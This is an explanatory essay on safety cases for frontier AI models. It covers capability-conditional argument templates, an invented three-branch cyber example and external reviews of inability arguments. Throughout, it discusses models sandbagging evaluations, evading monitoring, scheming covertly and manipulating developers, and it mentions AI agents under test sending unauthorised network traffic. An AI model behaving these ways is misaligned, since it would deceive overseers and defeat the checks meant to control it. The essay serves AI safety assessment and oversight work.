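# Safety arguments prepared before an AI model's capabilities are known

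## Safety cases, capability evaluations and why arguments would be prepared early

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical sites write them for regulators, and since about 2024 AI companies and researchers have tried to adapt them to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Unlike with a railway, nobody fully knows what a frontier model can do until it exists, and the right argument for its safety depends on what it can do. One response is to draft several arguments before training, one for a model that turns out too weak to cause serious harm and others for stronger models, and to agree beforehand which argument to use for which test results.

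### Claim, argument and evidence

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries followed after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, a regulator typically wrote design rules and a company showed that it had followed them. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, attribute the change to doubts that such rules led anyone to examine whether the whole system was safe. Under the newer approach, the developer may use whatever methods suit the system but must show that the risk is acceptable. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

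Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and sketch one for a hypothetical AI model. The scope is a network with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that anyone with a free account can use online, while a second AI system monitors the traffic and reports suspected misuse to staff. The objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. The argument is that the model could not cause harm on that scale even if it tried, because its abilities stay below a set of red lines. The evidence includes test results, expert advice on where to set the red lines and a report from outside specialists who attacked the system.

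Suppose the claim is that a model cannot break into a well-defended computer network, and the evidence is that it failed every practice intrusion it was given. The failures do not establish the claim by themselves, so the argument has to explain why the practice networks are no harder than real ones, why the testers can be confident that they saw the model's best effort, and why a patient criminal would not get further. Each step in the argument is a smaller claim that needs its own evidence.

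Safety cases can easily leave out the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim. Feakins and colleagues discuss a published template that is used to argue that a model is too weak for serious cyberattacks. They object that it places evidence directly under the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no reasoning in between. As a result, a reader can check that the tests took place but can't tell whether they were the right ones.

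The field has also not settled how safe is safe enough. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over a system's whole deployment. For a one-year deployment, that is ten thousand times the figure in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. The gap is very large, though the comparison is rough because both figures are illustrations and the catastrophes they refer to are not identical.

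### Why abilities come to light after training

A company that builds a frontier model first chooses a network design, a body of data and an amount of computing power. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts what comes next in the data, which is mostly text, and the training software adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Buhl and colleagues imagine a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to pretrain on text from the web. In post-training, the company turns the model into a usable assistant. People compare its answers, and further training favours the kind they prefer. Developers also train models on problems with checkable solutions, such as programming tasks. Release is the last stage, when the company may use the model internally, sell access through an online interface, or publish the parameters for anyone to run.

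AI developers choose what goes into training and the general direction, but they don't write down a list of abilities and build to it. Aircraft engine designers, by contrast, specify an engine's thrust and then test whether the engine delivers it. AI developers can influence a model's abilities by adding code to the training data or removing virology papers, but the same training that makes a model better at finding bugs for a programmer may make it better at finding them for an attacker. Buhl and colleagues point out that even developers lack a mechanistic understanding of their own systems, so they can't read a model's abilities off its finished parameters and have to test for them instead.

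A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that bears on risk. Testers cannot ask a model to help release a real pathogen, so they use what Clymer and colleagues call proxy tasks. A red team, a group playing the attacker, first works out how a user or the model itself might cause a disaster. It then designs safer tasks so that a model that cannot do them could not carry out the plan either.

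The results depend heavily on elicitation, which is testers' effort to get the best performance they can from a model. A model that fails with a plain instruction may succeed with a better one, or with "scaffolding", software that gives it tools and lets it work through many steps. Testers can also fine-tune the model, training it a little further on the task itself. Clymer and colleagues regard fine-tuning on human demonstrations as the best available check. Failure after this training is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, at least using the methods demonstrated. They treat failure after reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error, as weaker evidence.

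A single success in a capability evaluation is enough to show that a model has an ability, but a failure doesn't show that the ability is absent, because another team or more effort might have found it. Buhl and colleagues add that future systems might strategically change their behaviour to pass, in which case even a careful test could underestimate their abilities.

Elicitation also improves after testing, because users keep finding better prompts and scaffolding for the same model. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues therefore includes a safety margin between the measured result and the level regarded as dangerous. The margin allows for a year of expected progress in prompting and scaffolding, plus some further training. Once those allowances are used up, the developer has to prepare a new case. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how companies' safety policies change without notice, reproduces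 a cruder rule from one developer, which is to reassess once six months' worth of new elicitation methods have accumulated. The policy's drafters admit that they use calendar months because they have no metric for how much the new methods add.

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that the developer regards as dangerous. A model that reaches it needs a different safety argument or stronger protection. Several companies publish such thresholds. Choosing one requires judging how much help a model would have to give before a real attack became much more likely. Buhl and colleagues list justifying that choice and measuring the ability itself among the core difficulties of arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

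### Four families of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments for an AI system's safety into four families:

- An inability argument is that the model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, even with its safeguards removed.
- A control argument is that the model cannot cause the harm given the restrictions around it, such as monitoring or a lack of internet access.
- A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause the harm but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
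- A deference argument is that AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the model to be safe.

They expect developers to work through the families in that order as models become more powerful. Buhl and colleagues also predict that early safety cases will mostly be inability arguments, because companies already run the necessary tests, and that these arguments will stop being enough once models cross the thresholds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took a similar view in 2024. It judged that capability evaluations were enough for severe risks such as irreversible loss of control, because the models of the time were too weak to pose them.

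Control arguments also hold only up to a certain level of capability, because they assume that the red team can find attacks at least as good as the model's own. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which applies the scheme to AI systems that might manipulate their developers' staff, points out that this assumption becomes hard to defend once a model is about as capable as a human expert. Trustworthiness arguments have no such limit, but methods for supporting them are immature. Developers would have to show that good behaviour under test continues in use, where conditions differ and a rare input that testing missed might set off a disastrous response.

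The best-developed argument, inability, is therefore available while the stakes are low and fails as they rise. For some harms it seems to be failing already. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) presents the two products as one underlying model. Anthropic says it can offer Fable to all users because Fable has cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. This is the outline of a safeguard argument rather than an inability argument. A safeguard argument holds that a model able to cause harm is safe because specified protections keep the risk acceptable. In the terms of Clymer and colleagues, it relies mainly on control, with some trustworthiness where the protection consists of training the model to refuse.

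*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls it an open question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes as fast as AI. It also warns that they can create a false sense of safety, since no safety case can rule out risks that its writers failed to imagine. This warning applies even more to an argument drafted before the model exists.

### The case for starting before training

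Engineers in older industries start safety cases early. A nuclear regulator may comment on drafts while the plant is still being designed, and Buhl and colleagues advise AI developers to sketch the argument when they plan a training run. Part of the reason is that some precautions are only possible at that stage. If the draft relies on the model knowing little about dangerous pathogens, the team can filter that material out of the pretraining data. After pretraining, the team would have to try to remove or suppress what the model had learned.

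Feakins and colleagues think most work on frontier AI wrongly treats the safety case as a justification written after development, in which the developer reports having looked for problems and found none. Aircraft, they argue by comparison, are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes didn't crash. The criticism is partly fair, but an engineer who knows how an engine works can achieve much more through early design decisions than an AI training team currently can.

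The other reason to prepare arguments early is to avoid delaying release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google's policy, under which external releases and large-scale internal ones wait until a governance body finds the safety case adequate for each critical capability level that the model has reached. Under a rule like that, each week spent writing and reviewing the case after training delays the release of a finished product by a week.

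Anthropic and OpenAI now release models so often that a delay of a few weeks matters. According to a table kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, Opus 4.7 on 16 April, Opus 4.8 on 28 May and Opus 5 on 24 July, at intervals of ten, six and eight weeks. It also released a separate model, Claude Fable 5, between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February, GPT-5.4 on 5 March, GPT-5.5 on 23 April and GPT-5.6 on 9 July, at intervals of four, seven and eleven weeks. Competition adds to the pressure. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a July 2026 report on Epoch's index of model capability, first place had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. On that record, a company that held back a leading model for a two-month review could expect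 it to rank second by the time it was released.

These dates show how often a release decision falls due, but not how long a proper review takes or how much of it a company can finish during training. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) want laboratories to publish how long each generation took to build and how long an independent team with full access needed to check it. They worry about "review debt", which builds up when a company trains or releases the next model before anyone has properly assessed what turned up in the last one. In their one example, from May 2026, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents under test, but only an audit in July revealed its wider significance. That delay of about two months is as long as many of the gaps between releases, though Rosenbacke and colleagues rightly decline to derive a general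 ratio from a single incident.

They also borrow an idea from medicine, where researchers register a trial's success criteria in advance so that they cannot later change them to fit the result. Doing the same would help here, because a team that has spent months on a model and has a set launch date is badly placed to decide for the first time what a worrying test score means.

These considerations suggest a capability-conditional template, which is a set of outline safety arguments, called branches, agreed before a model is finished, with a selection rule for choosing a branch based on the model's evaluation results. AISI gave a version of the rationale in 2024, in response to the objection that AI progress might level off before severe risks became possible. It said that safety research should cover both possibilities because nobody could be sure. AISI also conceded that writing a detailed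 sketch of a safety case in advance involves a good deal of guesswork, and that guessed details make the sketch less widely applicable.

How much harm the guesswork does depends on how predictably models improve. If each new model were slightly stronger than the last, a few branches might serve for years. It is less clear whether branches written before training can anticipate a model that surprises its developers, for instance by being unexpectedly strong in one dangerous field and ordinary in the rest. If the finished model fits none of the prepared arguments, its developer and reviewers need to know what happens next, with release perhaps only weeks away.

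## What a capability-conditional argument template contains

In work on safety cases, a template is a reusable blueprint for a whole case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way and reserves "pattern" for a smaller piece of argument that recurs in many cases. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a worked example with a single argument, that a model is too weak to add much to the risk of cyberattack. A capability-conditional template needs more parts because it has to cover several arguments.

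### The parts

- The top claim is what the developer has to show, whichever branch applies.
- A branch is an outline argument for the top claim, with entry conditions that a model must meet before the developer may use it.
- The selection rule maps evaluation results to a branch.
- The blanks are the places where evidence about the finished model will go.
- The ending conditions are events after which a branch no longer holds, such as a change in the model's tools.
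- The fallback rule is the agreed instruction for a model that meets the conditions of no branch, for instance to hold it back.
- The record of agreement lists who has accepted which parts and what they have promised to do.

The top claim has to specify a form of release and a period. An argument that works for a model behind a company's own interface may fail for one that anyone can download, because the developer cannot take downloaded copies offline, as Goemans and colleagues point out. The claim also has to describe which risks are unacceptable. Goemans and colleagues word theirs without a number because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical risk limit for frontier AI. That is honest, but it leaves a lot to interpret once the developer has a finished model and a launch date. A template with such a claim should at least list the harms that would count as unacceptable.

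A branch's entry conditions determine which safety argument the developer has to complete, but meeting them doesn't make the model safe. If the branch relies on safeguards, the developer can't complete the argument unless those safeguards work.

Besides a pass mark, a selection rule has to specify which version of the model the testers examine, how much elicitation they attempt, how large a safety margin they leave, and which result counts when two tests disagree. Otherwise a developer could run the tests several ways and choose among the results afterwards.

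A developer can complete much of a safety argument before training the model. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, the developer starts from risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer then picks proxy tasks for each risk model, decides how to run them, and compares the AI's score with that of a more skilled attacker, such as a cybersecurity apprentice. Only obtaining the AI's score requires the trained model. The developer also records the assumptions behind each step as "side-claims" (for instance, that the tasks resemble real attacks) and the known ways a step could fail as "defeaters". Reviewers can dispute all of these months before there is a product whose release they might delay.

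Goemans and colleagues also give an example of an ending condition. Tests can cover only known kinds of attack, so the developer has to watch for new kinds after release and follow a written protocol for revising the case if any appear.

*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a 2025 AISI post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, describes a simple process in which a writer sends the safety case to a red team, which either returns it with objections or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also return it with objections. A template needs a more detailed record than a single approval, because a reviewer might accept the reasoning in a branch but think its entry threshold is too generous. If the record doesn't show the difference, the developer can later cite the approval as covering both.

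### Evaluation plans, single arguments and policies

An evaluation plan lists tests, and perhaps dates and pass marks, but not why passing them would make release acceptable. People who rely on such a plan are usually making an inability argument without writing it down. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which introduced the work by Goemans and colleagues in November 2024, says that writing the argument out makes it easier to find specific disagreements and to see where the argument might fail for later models.

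A template with a single argument contains the reasons for considering the model safe, but if the model scores too high, that argument fails and the developer has to start another as the launch date approaches.

Company safety policies come closest to a capability-conditional template, because they too attach different consequences to different levels of ability. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the "High" level in a field such as cybersecurity must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research organisation that tests frontier models, found that policies also set conditions for halting development if protections prove insufficient. A policy can impose such duties without giving any reason to think that a particular set of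 safeguards is adequate for a particular model. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues accordingly treat a policy as something that applies across all of a company's systems, and a safety case as the means of testing one system against it. A capability-conditional template would fall between the two, because it covers one planned model whose abilities are not yet known.

### What exists in public

No developer and reviewer appear to have published a complete template of this kind, so anyone who wants one has to assemble it from partial proposals. Goemans and colleagues supply most of a branch for weak models. For strong models, a post on Anthropic's alignment site sketches candidate arguments for ASL-4, a capability level that the company's models had not reached when the post appeared. Lee and colleagues add reusable patterns for decisions that depend on a threshold and for models that change after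 release, but they do not provide a set of branches that a developer and a reviewer have agreed on.

AISI reported in 2024 that it was working on safety cases for more capable systems. In April 2026, the latest entry in AISI's list of posts on safety cases was from February 2025, and the list included no template for those systems. The list covers only AISI's own posts, so it is weak evidence about what AISI's staff or their partners have written elsewhere.

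In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify its practices, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By 18 November, the company counted safety cases among the processes it had introduced (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release to outsiders. Those reviews would be natural points to apply a selection rule.

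Private agreements may go further. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reported in August 2026 that the White House had talked with OpenAI and Anthropic about a framework for evaluating cyber risks and did not plan to publish the details. The framework may not contain any safety arguments, but outsiders cannot check.

### An invented cyber example with three branches

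The outline of a full template comes from AISI's distinction between low-, medium- and high-capability safety cases. For a low-capability model, tests showing that it is too weak to cause serious harm can be enough. A medium-capability case also needs safeguards against misuse. In a high-capability case, the developer also has to allow for a model that might do badly on tests on purpose (sandbagging) or try to defeat its safeguards. AISI did not propose thresholds between the three, so the numbers below are made up.

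Suppose a developer is about to train a model called Heron and plans to offer it through the developer's own interface for six months. The safety argument's top claim is that offering Heron this way will not materially improve anyone's chances of disabling a hospital, power grid or water supply. Before training starts, the developer and an outside reviewer agree on 40 short tasks that a cybersecurity apprentice can usually solve, and on 20 simulated break-ins that take an experienced professional several days. They also agree on a set of evasion tests, which check whether Heron can hide its abilities from testers or get around monitoring. All results count only if Heron has first had a stated amount of fine-tuning and scaffolding work.

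| Branch | Results that open it | Outline argument | Evidence to gather | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | At most 8 short tasks solved, no break-ins, no evasion found | Heron fails at the easy parts of an attack, so it gives attackers no useful help | Proof that the testers got Heron's best performance | A retest above either limit |
| Medium | More than 8 short tasks or at least 1 break-in, but at most 5 break-ins, and no evasion found | Heron could help an attacker, but refusals, account checks and monitoring keep the added risk acceptable | Results from an outside red team that tries to get usable help | A working public method of bypassing the refusals |
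| High | More than 5 break-ins | The medium argument, plus containment that would hold even if Heron worked against it | Results from a red team that plays Heron's part and attacks the containment | Any change to Heron's tools, permissions or containment |

If Heron solves 31 short tasks and completes 2 break-ins, the medium branch applies. Whatever Heron's other scores, the developer can no longer claim that it is useless to attackers and has to show that the safeguards work. The developer still needs part of the inability argument. AISI notes that a case built on safeguards against misuse must also show that the model could not cause the harm intentionally, because refusals and account checks only protect against users.

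Now suppose that Heron solves 6 short tasks and no break-ins, but the evasion tests show that it recognised a test and underperformed. Its low scores are therefore weak evidence of what it can't do, and it doesn't qualify for the low or medium branch. It doesn't qualify for the high branch either, because that requires more than 5 completed break-ins, so the fallback rule applies. The developer and reviewer could have avoided this gap by sending every model that fails the evasion tests to the high branch, and a careful reviewer would probably have suggested this, but they can't fix gaps in the template that they haven't noticed.

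The example also assigns different arguments to a model that solves 8 short tasks and one that solves 9, although the two models hardly differ. AISI thinks confidence in an inability argument should fall gradually as results approach a threshold. Near the threshold, testers are less sure that the tasks reflect real attacks, that the threshold is in the right place and that the model is not sandbagging. A developer whose model solves 8 tasks would therefore have to provide more supporting evidence than one whose model solves 1, even though both models are in the low branch.

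### RobotCorp: a case written before its evidence

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) describes a trial that gives some idea of how much an argument can establish at this early stage. The trial used an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in factories and laboratories. The company wants an AI coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for its products. Over twelve weeks, a team of four played the experts who write the safety case and the managers who rely on it. Their main aim was to test a method for showing that decision-makers understand what they are approving.

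The team first set out to decide whether to deploy the agent. They hoped to reuse Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 lacked the abilities needed for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that its users don't share. They couldn't, because the argument covered only use inside Google under Google's own oversight, and because Barrett and colleagues take its threshold for severe harm to be above $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. So the team narrowed the agent's use to product development and replaced the deployment decision with an earlier one. At a project gate, a scheduled review at which managers decide whether to continue, the head of product development would decide only whether to pay for the controls and evidence needed for a later deployment decision.

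In the resulting case, Barrett and colleagues claim only that if RobotCorp built the specified controls and the evidence then met its targets, RobotCorp could argue that the agent is safe to deploy.

Within those limits, the draft is quite specific. Its top claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm from three months' use is below 1 in 10,000, where unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death or more than one casualty. The team divided this maximum probability equally between harm that involves human malice and harm that does not, then split the second half equally between mistakes and scheming, which leaves 1 in 40,000 for scheming. One supporting claim is that code review will catch at least a proportion E of the harmful changes that testers plant, though E has no value yet. The evidence entries, marked "To be gathered", describe particular experiments, such as comparing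 reviewers who see the agent's explanation of a change with reviewers who do not.

The review claim covers one combination of model version, scaffold and permissions, and it ends if any of them changes. The agent may then propose code but may not merge it into the product until the new combination passes the checks.

Drafting early also exposed problems that could be found without test results. The team listed eighteen defeaters, most of them unresolved, and expects to remove the inherited inability argument because its evidence is weak. Nobody derived the figure of 1 in 10,000, and the case was too immature for a confidence assessment. Harm through product code is assigned the full 1 in 40,000 allowed for scheming, which leaves nothing for other routes, such as diverting company money to buy computing power. Barrett and colleagues note that they had not yet set the allocations. A reviewer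 who caught this at the gate could have it corrected before anyone paid for an experiment.

The trial only partly supports capability-conditional templates. RobotCorp is fictional, and Gemini 2.5 already existed. The missing evidence was about the controls around the model, so the trial doesn't show that anyone can write an equally specific argument for a model that hasn't been trained yet.

### The argument in five premises

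The case for preparing such a template rests on five premises:

1. Developers and reviewers can write the arguments before the model exists.
2. The branches cover the capability profiles that may appear, a capability profile being a model's levels of ability across all the domains that matter for risk.
3. The agreed tests identify the right branch for the finished model.
4. The chosen argument, once the developer has filled it in, supports the claim that the model is safe.
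5. The outcome binds the developer.

If all five hold, the developer can make a sound release decision soon after testing, on terms it accepted before it knew whether they would be convenient.

The first premise is plainly true if it means only that an outline can be written before the model is known, since Goemans and colleagues have already written one with the model left blank. For the template to work, the outline must also still be the right one when the model arrives. If the guesswork that AISI warned of turns out wrong, the developer may have to rewrite the branch when it was supposed to be ready.

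The second and fourth premises are hard to satisfy together. Broad branches ("the model is dangerous in some field, and safeguards are in place") cover almost any profile but give little reason to believe that a particular model is safe. Narrow branches can support a stronger argument, but more models will fit none of them. Adding branches helps up to a point, but each one takes time to write and review, and most will never apply.

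Some errors under the third premise are more harmful than others. If tests wrongly place Heron in the medium branch, the developer spends money on safeguards it didn't need. If they wrongly place it in the low branch, a model that can help attackers is released without those safeguards. The tests are also least reliable for models that can sandbag, where a wrong choice could do the most damage.

A selection rule can work as intended and still pick an argument that fails. In their 2025 post, Buhl and colleagues conceded that nobody could yet write full and correct safety cases for frontier AI, partly because nobody knew how to make robust arguments that such systems are safe. The difficulty is greatest in the high-capability branch. A developer and reviewer might reasonably agree in advance that no model in that branch may be publicly released until someone finds an argument that works, but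 the branch would then contain a prohibition rather than a safety argument to fill in.

The fifth premise is about the developer's conduct. A company that keeps its template private and follows it voluntarily may still save time and think more clearly. But outsiders have little reason to rely on a selection rule that the developer can drop when it dislikes the result. In September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls and independent external audits. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test. A signatory could agree on a template with its auditor, release a model in breach of that template, and face no penalty under the accord.

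## The branch for models that lack a dangerous capability

The low branch in the Heron example relies on an inability argument. Goemans and colleagues developed one for cyberattacks in enough detail to show which steps a developer could finish before training and which require the model itself.

### From the top claim to a test score

A complete safety case would divide the overall risk into domains, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Goemans and colleagues develop only the cyber part, where the top claim is that releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. A developer would also have to show that the list of domains is complete and that risks that are acceptable separately don't add up to an unacceptable total.

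The next step separates conventional cyberattacks, which use techniques that defenders already know, from novel ones. Tests cover only conventional attacks, so for novel ones the developer relies on monitoring and revision, with an emergency procedure for taking the system offline. This part of the argument therefore rests on the developer's promise to react in time rather than on evidence that the model can't carry out such attacks. Goemans and colleagues concede that harm might occur faster than monitoring can catch it and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

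For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models. The template ranks attackers in seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced state. In the worked example, a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst with $1,000 and several weeks to spare, attacks critical infrastructure. The AI system gives "uplift" if it raises this person's performance to at least the next tier, a cybersecurity apprentice with one to three years' experience. Developers need to test only the easiest harmful scenarios, on the theory that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that tasks that are easy for people are also easy for the model.

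Another gap in the definition of uplift is that it counts gains in skill but not in volume. A model that let one apprentice attack a thousand companies instead of ten, at an apprentice's usual level of skill, would provide no uplift under this definition. Goemans and colleagues leave this gap for later research.

Proxy tasks turn the risk model into something testers can measure. The template uses "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system. One set tests whether the model can discover vulnerabilities, and another tests whether it can exploit them. The developer sets the pass marks by estimating how people in each tier would score with only internet search to help them. Experiments are the best way to make these estimates, but volunteers don't have a real criminal's motives or constraints.

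The developer then chooses the evaluation settings. In a human uplift experiment, people try the tasks with the model's help. In an automated test, the model works through them as an agent, sometimes with hints from a tester. Goemans and colleagues want developers to consider both, because a skilled attacker might build an agent that does better than a person chatting with the model.

A score below the pass mark supports the top claim only if the testers got the model's best performance, so the developer has to rule out both inadequate elicitation and sandbagging. How hard the testers should try depends on the attacker. For sophisticated attackers, they should keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until accidental failures disappear and further effort makes little difference.

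### What can be fixed before training

| Step | What the developer can fix early | What has to wait for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The harms, form of release and period | Nothing, unless the release plan changes |
| Risk models | Attackers, methods and targets | Attack methods that come to light in the meantime |
| Proxy tasks and pass marks | The tasks, human baselines and safety margin | Checks that this model's scores predict what it does elsewhere |
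| Evaluation settings | The mix of human and automated tests | Tools and scaffolding that suit this model |
| Results | The format and who will check them | The scores |
| Adequacy of elicitation | A minimum effort and a stopping rule | Evidence that more effort no longer raises the scores |

Most of the reasoning falls in the middle column, which supports preparing this branch early. Early agreement also reduces a risk noted in the template, that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model does badly on. They can't choose tasks based on a model's failures before the model exists, although they may know where its predecessor was weak.

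Elicitation is harder to settle in advance. A developer can promise 500 hours of work on prompts and fine-tuning, but if scores are still rising at hour 500, the argument fails even though the developer kept the promise. The agreed rule therefore needs both a minimum number of hours and a condition based on the model's behaviour, such as no significant gain over the last several rounds.

### Why the argument weakens near a threshold

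An inability argument has many parts, most of which must be true at the same time. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) took a seven-part fragment of the cyber template and asked how confident a developer would need to be in each part to have 95 per cent confidence in the whole fragment. If the parts are independent, their probabilities multiply, so each needs a probability of 0.95<sup>1/7</sup>, about 99.3 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence in each part, confidence in the fragment would be about 70 per cent.

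The full argument has more than seven parts, so its requirements would be even stricter. The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, since a developer could support a claim with several lines of evidence, any of which might be enough. But it is hard to see how anyone could be 99.3 per cent sure that a set of puzzles represents attacks on a power grid.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues also estimated how likely the template's eight listed objections were to hold up. They used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as experts and obtained figures of 62 to 73 per cent for seven of the objections. Agreement among copies of one model is poor evidence that their estimates are right.

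A low score can offset some of this doubt. Heron's low branch allows at most 8 solved tasks out of 40. If Heron solves 1, testers would have to miss at least eight more that it could solve for the result to put it in the wrong branch, whereas if it solves 8, missing one is enough. AISI adds that such uncertainties matter more as capabilities advance. Sandbagging, one of these uncertainties, also becomes more plausible, because a model needs some skill to underperform convincingly.

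### When the argument should expire

An inability result applies only to the system tested, so the developer should reconsider it when the system changes. Fine-tuning is the clearest example, because it can add the missing ability directly. If the developer plans to let customers fine-tune the model, the testers should also fine-tune it before release. Without that test, the branch should stop applying when the developer first offers fine-tuning to customers. New tools, longer memory and wider permissions should also trigger a retest. A model that fails to exploit a flaw from a text description may succeed once it can run code and read the error messages.

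The argument can stop holding even if the model doesn't change. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) treats a safety case as a continuing process partly because the steps of an attack that don't involve AI may become easier. For example, if criminals start selling a simple kit for the hardest part of a break-in, a model that could help only with the rest becomes more dangerous. Feakins and colleagues also want attention to a system's capabilities throughout its life.

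A fixed end date is useful as a backstop because developers will miss some of these events. It shouldn't be the only condition, because an argument meant to last six months may stop being valid in its second week.

### A model that fails every test and then improves

Suppose Heron fails all 40 short tasks and all 20 simulated break-ins, with no sign of evasion, and the developer releases it under the low branch. Four months later, users share a new scaffold that lets Heron solve 12 of the short tasks, four more than the branch allows. Applying the selection rule gave a reasonable result on the day of the test, but the top claim covered six months and had no support for the last two.

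Goemans and colleagues advise evaluators to follow leaderboards and developer forums for techniques that work on similar models, but they acknowledge that some people will keep their improvements secret. A state might also have a private collection of software flaws that makes better fine-tuning data than anything the testers have. For both problems they recommend conservative thresholds, but they don't say how conservative, which depends on how quickly users improve a released model.

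A score of zero makes the margin harder to judge, because a model that was one step short on every task gets the same score as a model that was nowhere close. The template partly addresses this with automated tests under human oversight, in which a tester can vary the amount of help to find the least that the model needs to succeed. If Heron solves 15 tasks after one hint on each, its users may soon build a scaffold that supplies the equivalent of those hints. The developer and reviewer could therefore require Heron to stay under the limit with a hint as well as without one, which would have kept it out of the low branch.

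Even that rule can't anticipate every improvement, so the form of release matters. A developer that runs Heron on its own servers can retest it every month and turn on refusals and account checks when the score rises. But it has to build those protections before release, or Heron will remain available without them while engineers catch up, so the low branch saves less work than it appeared to. If the model is downloadable, retesting comes too late, because the developer can't add protections to copies people already have. Such a model should qualify for the low branch only if the developer can argue that no improvement an attacker could make would bring it up to the pass mark, which is a much stronger claim than that it failed the tests.

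### Google DeepMind's scheming case and its external review

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming, which the RobotCorp team later tried to reuse. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its situation. DeepMind tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could act covertly and whether it could discover and use facts about its deployment. The model did poorly, and DeepMind concluded that the model lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by scheming.

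*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of this argument. Six people from SaferAI, Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, and City St George's, University of London each spent about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified the argument's top claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved.

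The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases that Bloomfield helped to develop. Each reviewer first read the argument alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then checked the argument's scope and logic, listed the ways it thought severe harm could occur, weighed the test evidence and wrote three counter-arguments. Some of their complaints are about departures from the notation they favour, and these matter less than the gaps they found in the reasoning.

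The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to narrow claims, such as that Gemini did not reliably match the stealth of top humans on DeepMind's tasks. They found only weak support for the claims the safety case needed, which were about what Gemini could do in actual use. Nine of the eleven awareness tests measured much the same skill, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. DeepMind had also tested mainly the model on its own, but in use the model might have tools, stored memories and instructions that supplied some of the awareness it lacked. DeepMind acknowledged as a limitation that it had not ruled out sandbagging.

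The reviewers also attacked the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither involved hiding anything. The CrowdStrike example is strong evidence that ordinary oversight can fail to stop a disastrous change. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its losses fall below the $1 billion that the reviewers adopted as the financial threshold for severe harm. Because both were accidents, they are more relevant to DeepMind's top claim, which covers any severe harm by a misaligned model, than to deliberate scheming.

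The reviewers couldn't tell which decision the safety case was meant to support. Gemini's model card, the public summary of its design and testing, cites the case, which suggests it played a role in the release. But DeepMind's later safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The case applied to "internal deployment" without making clear whether that meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers held it to the standard of a deployment decision. If DeepMind intended it only as research, it didn't need many of the documents they listed as missing. They also praised the case for being more explicit than most public justifications of its kind.

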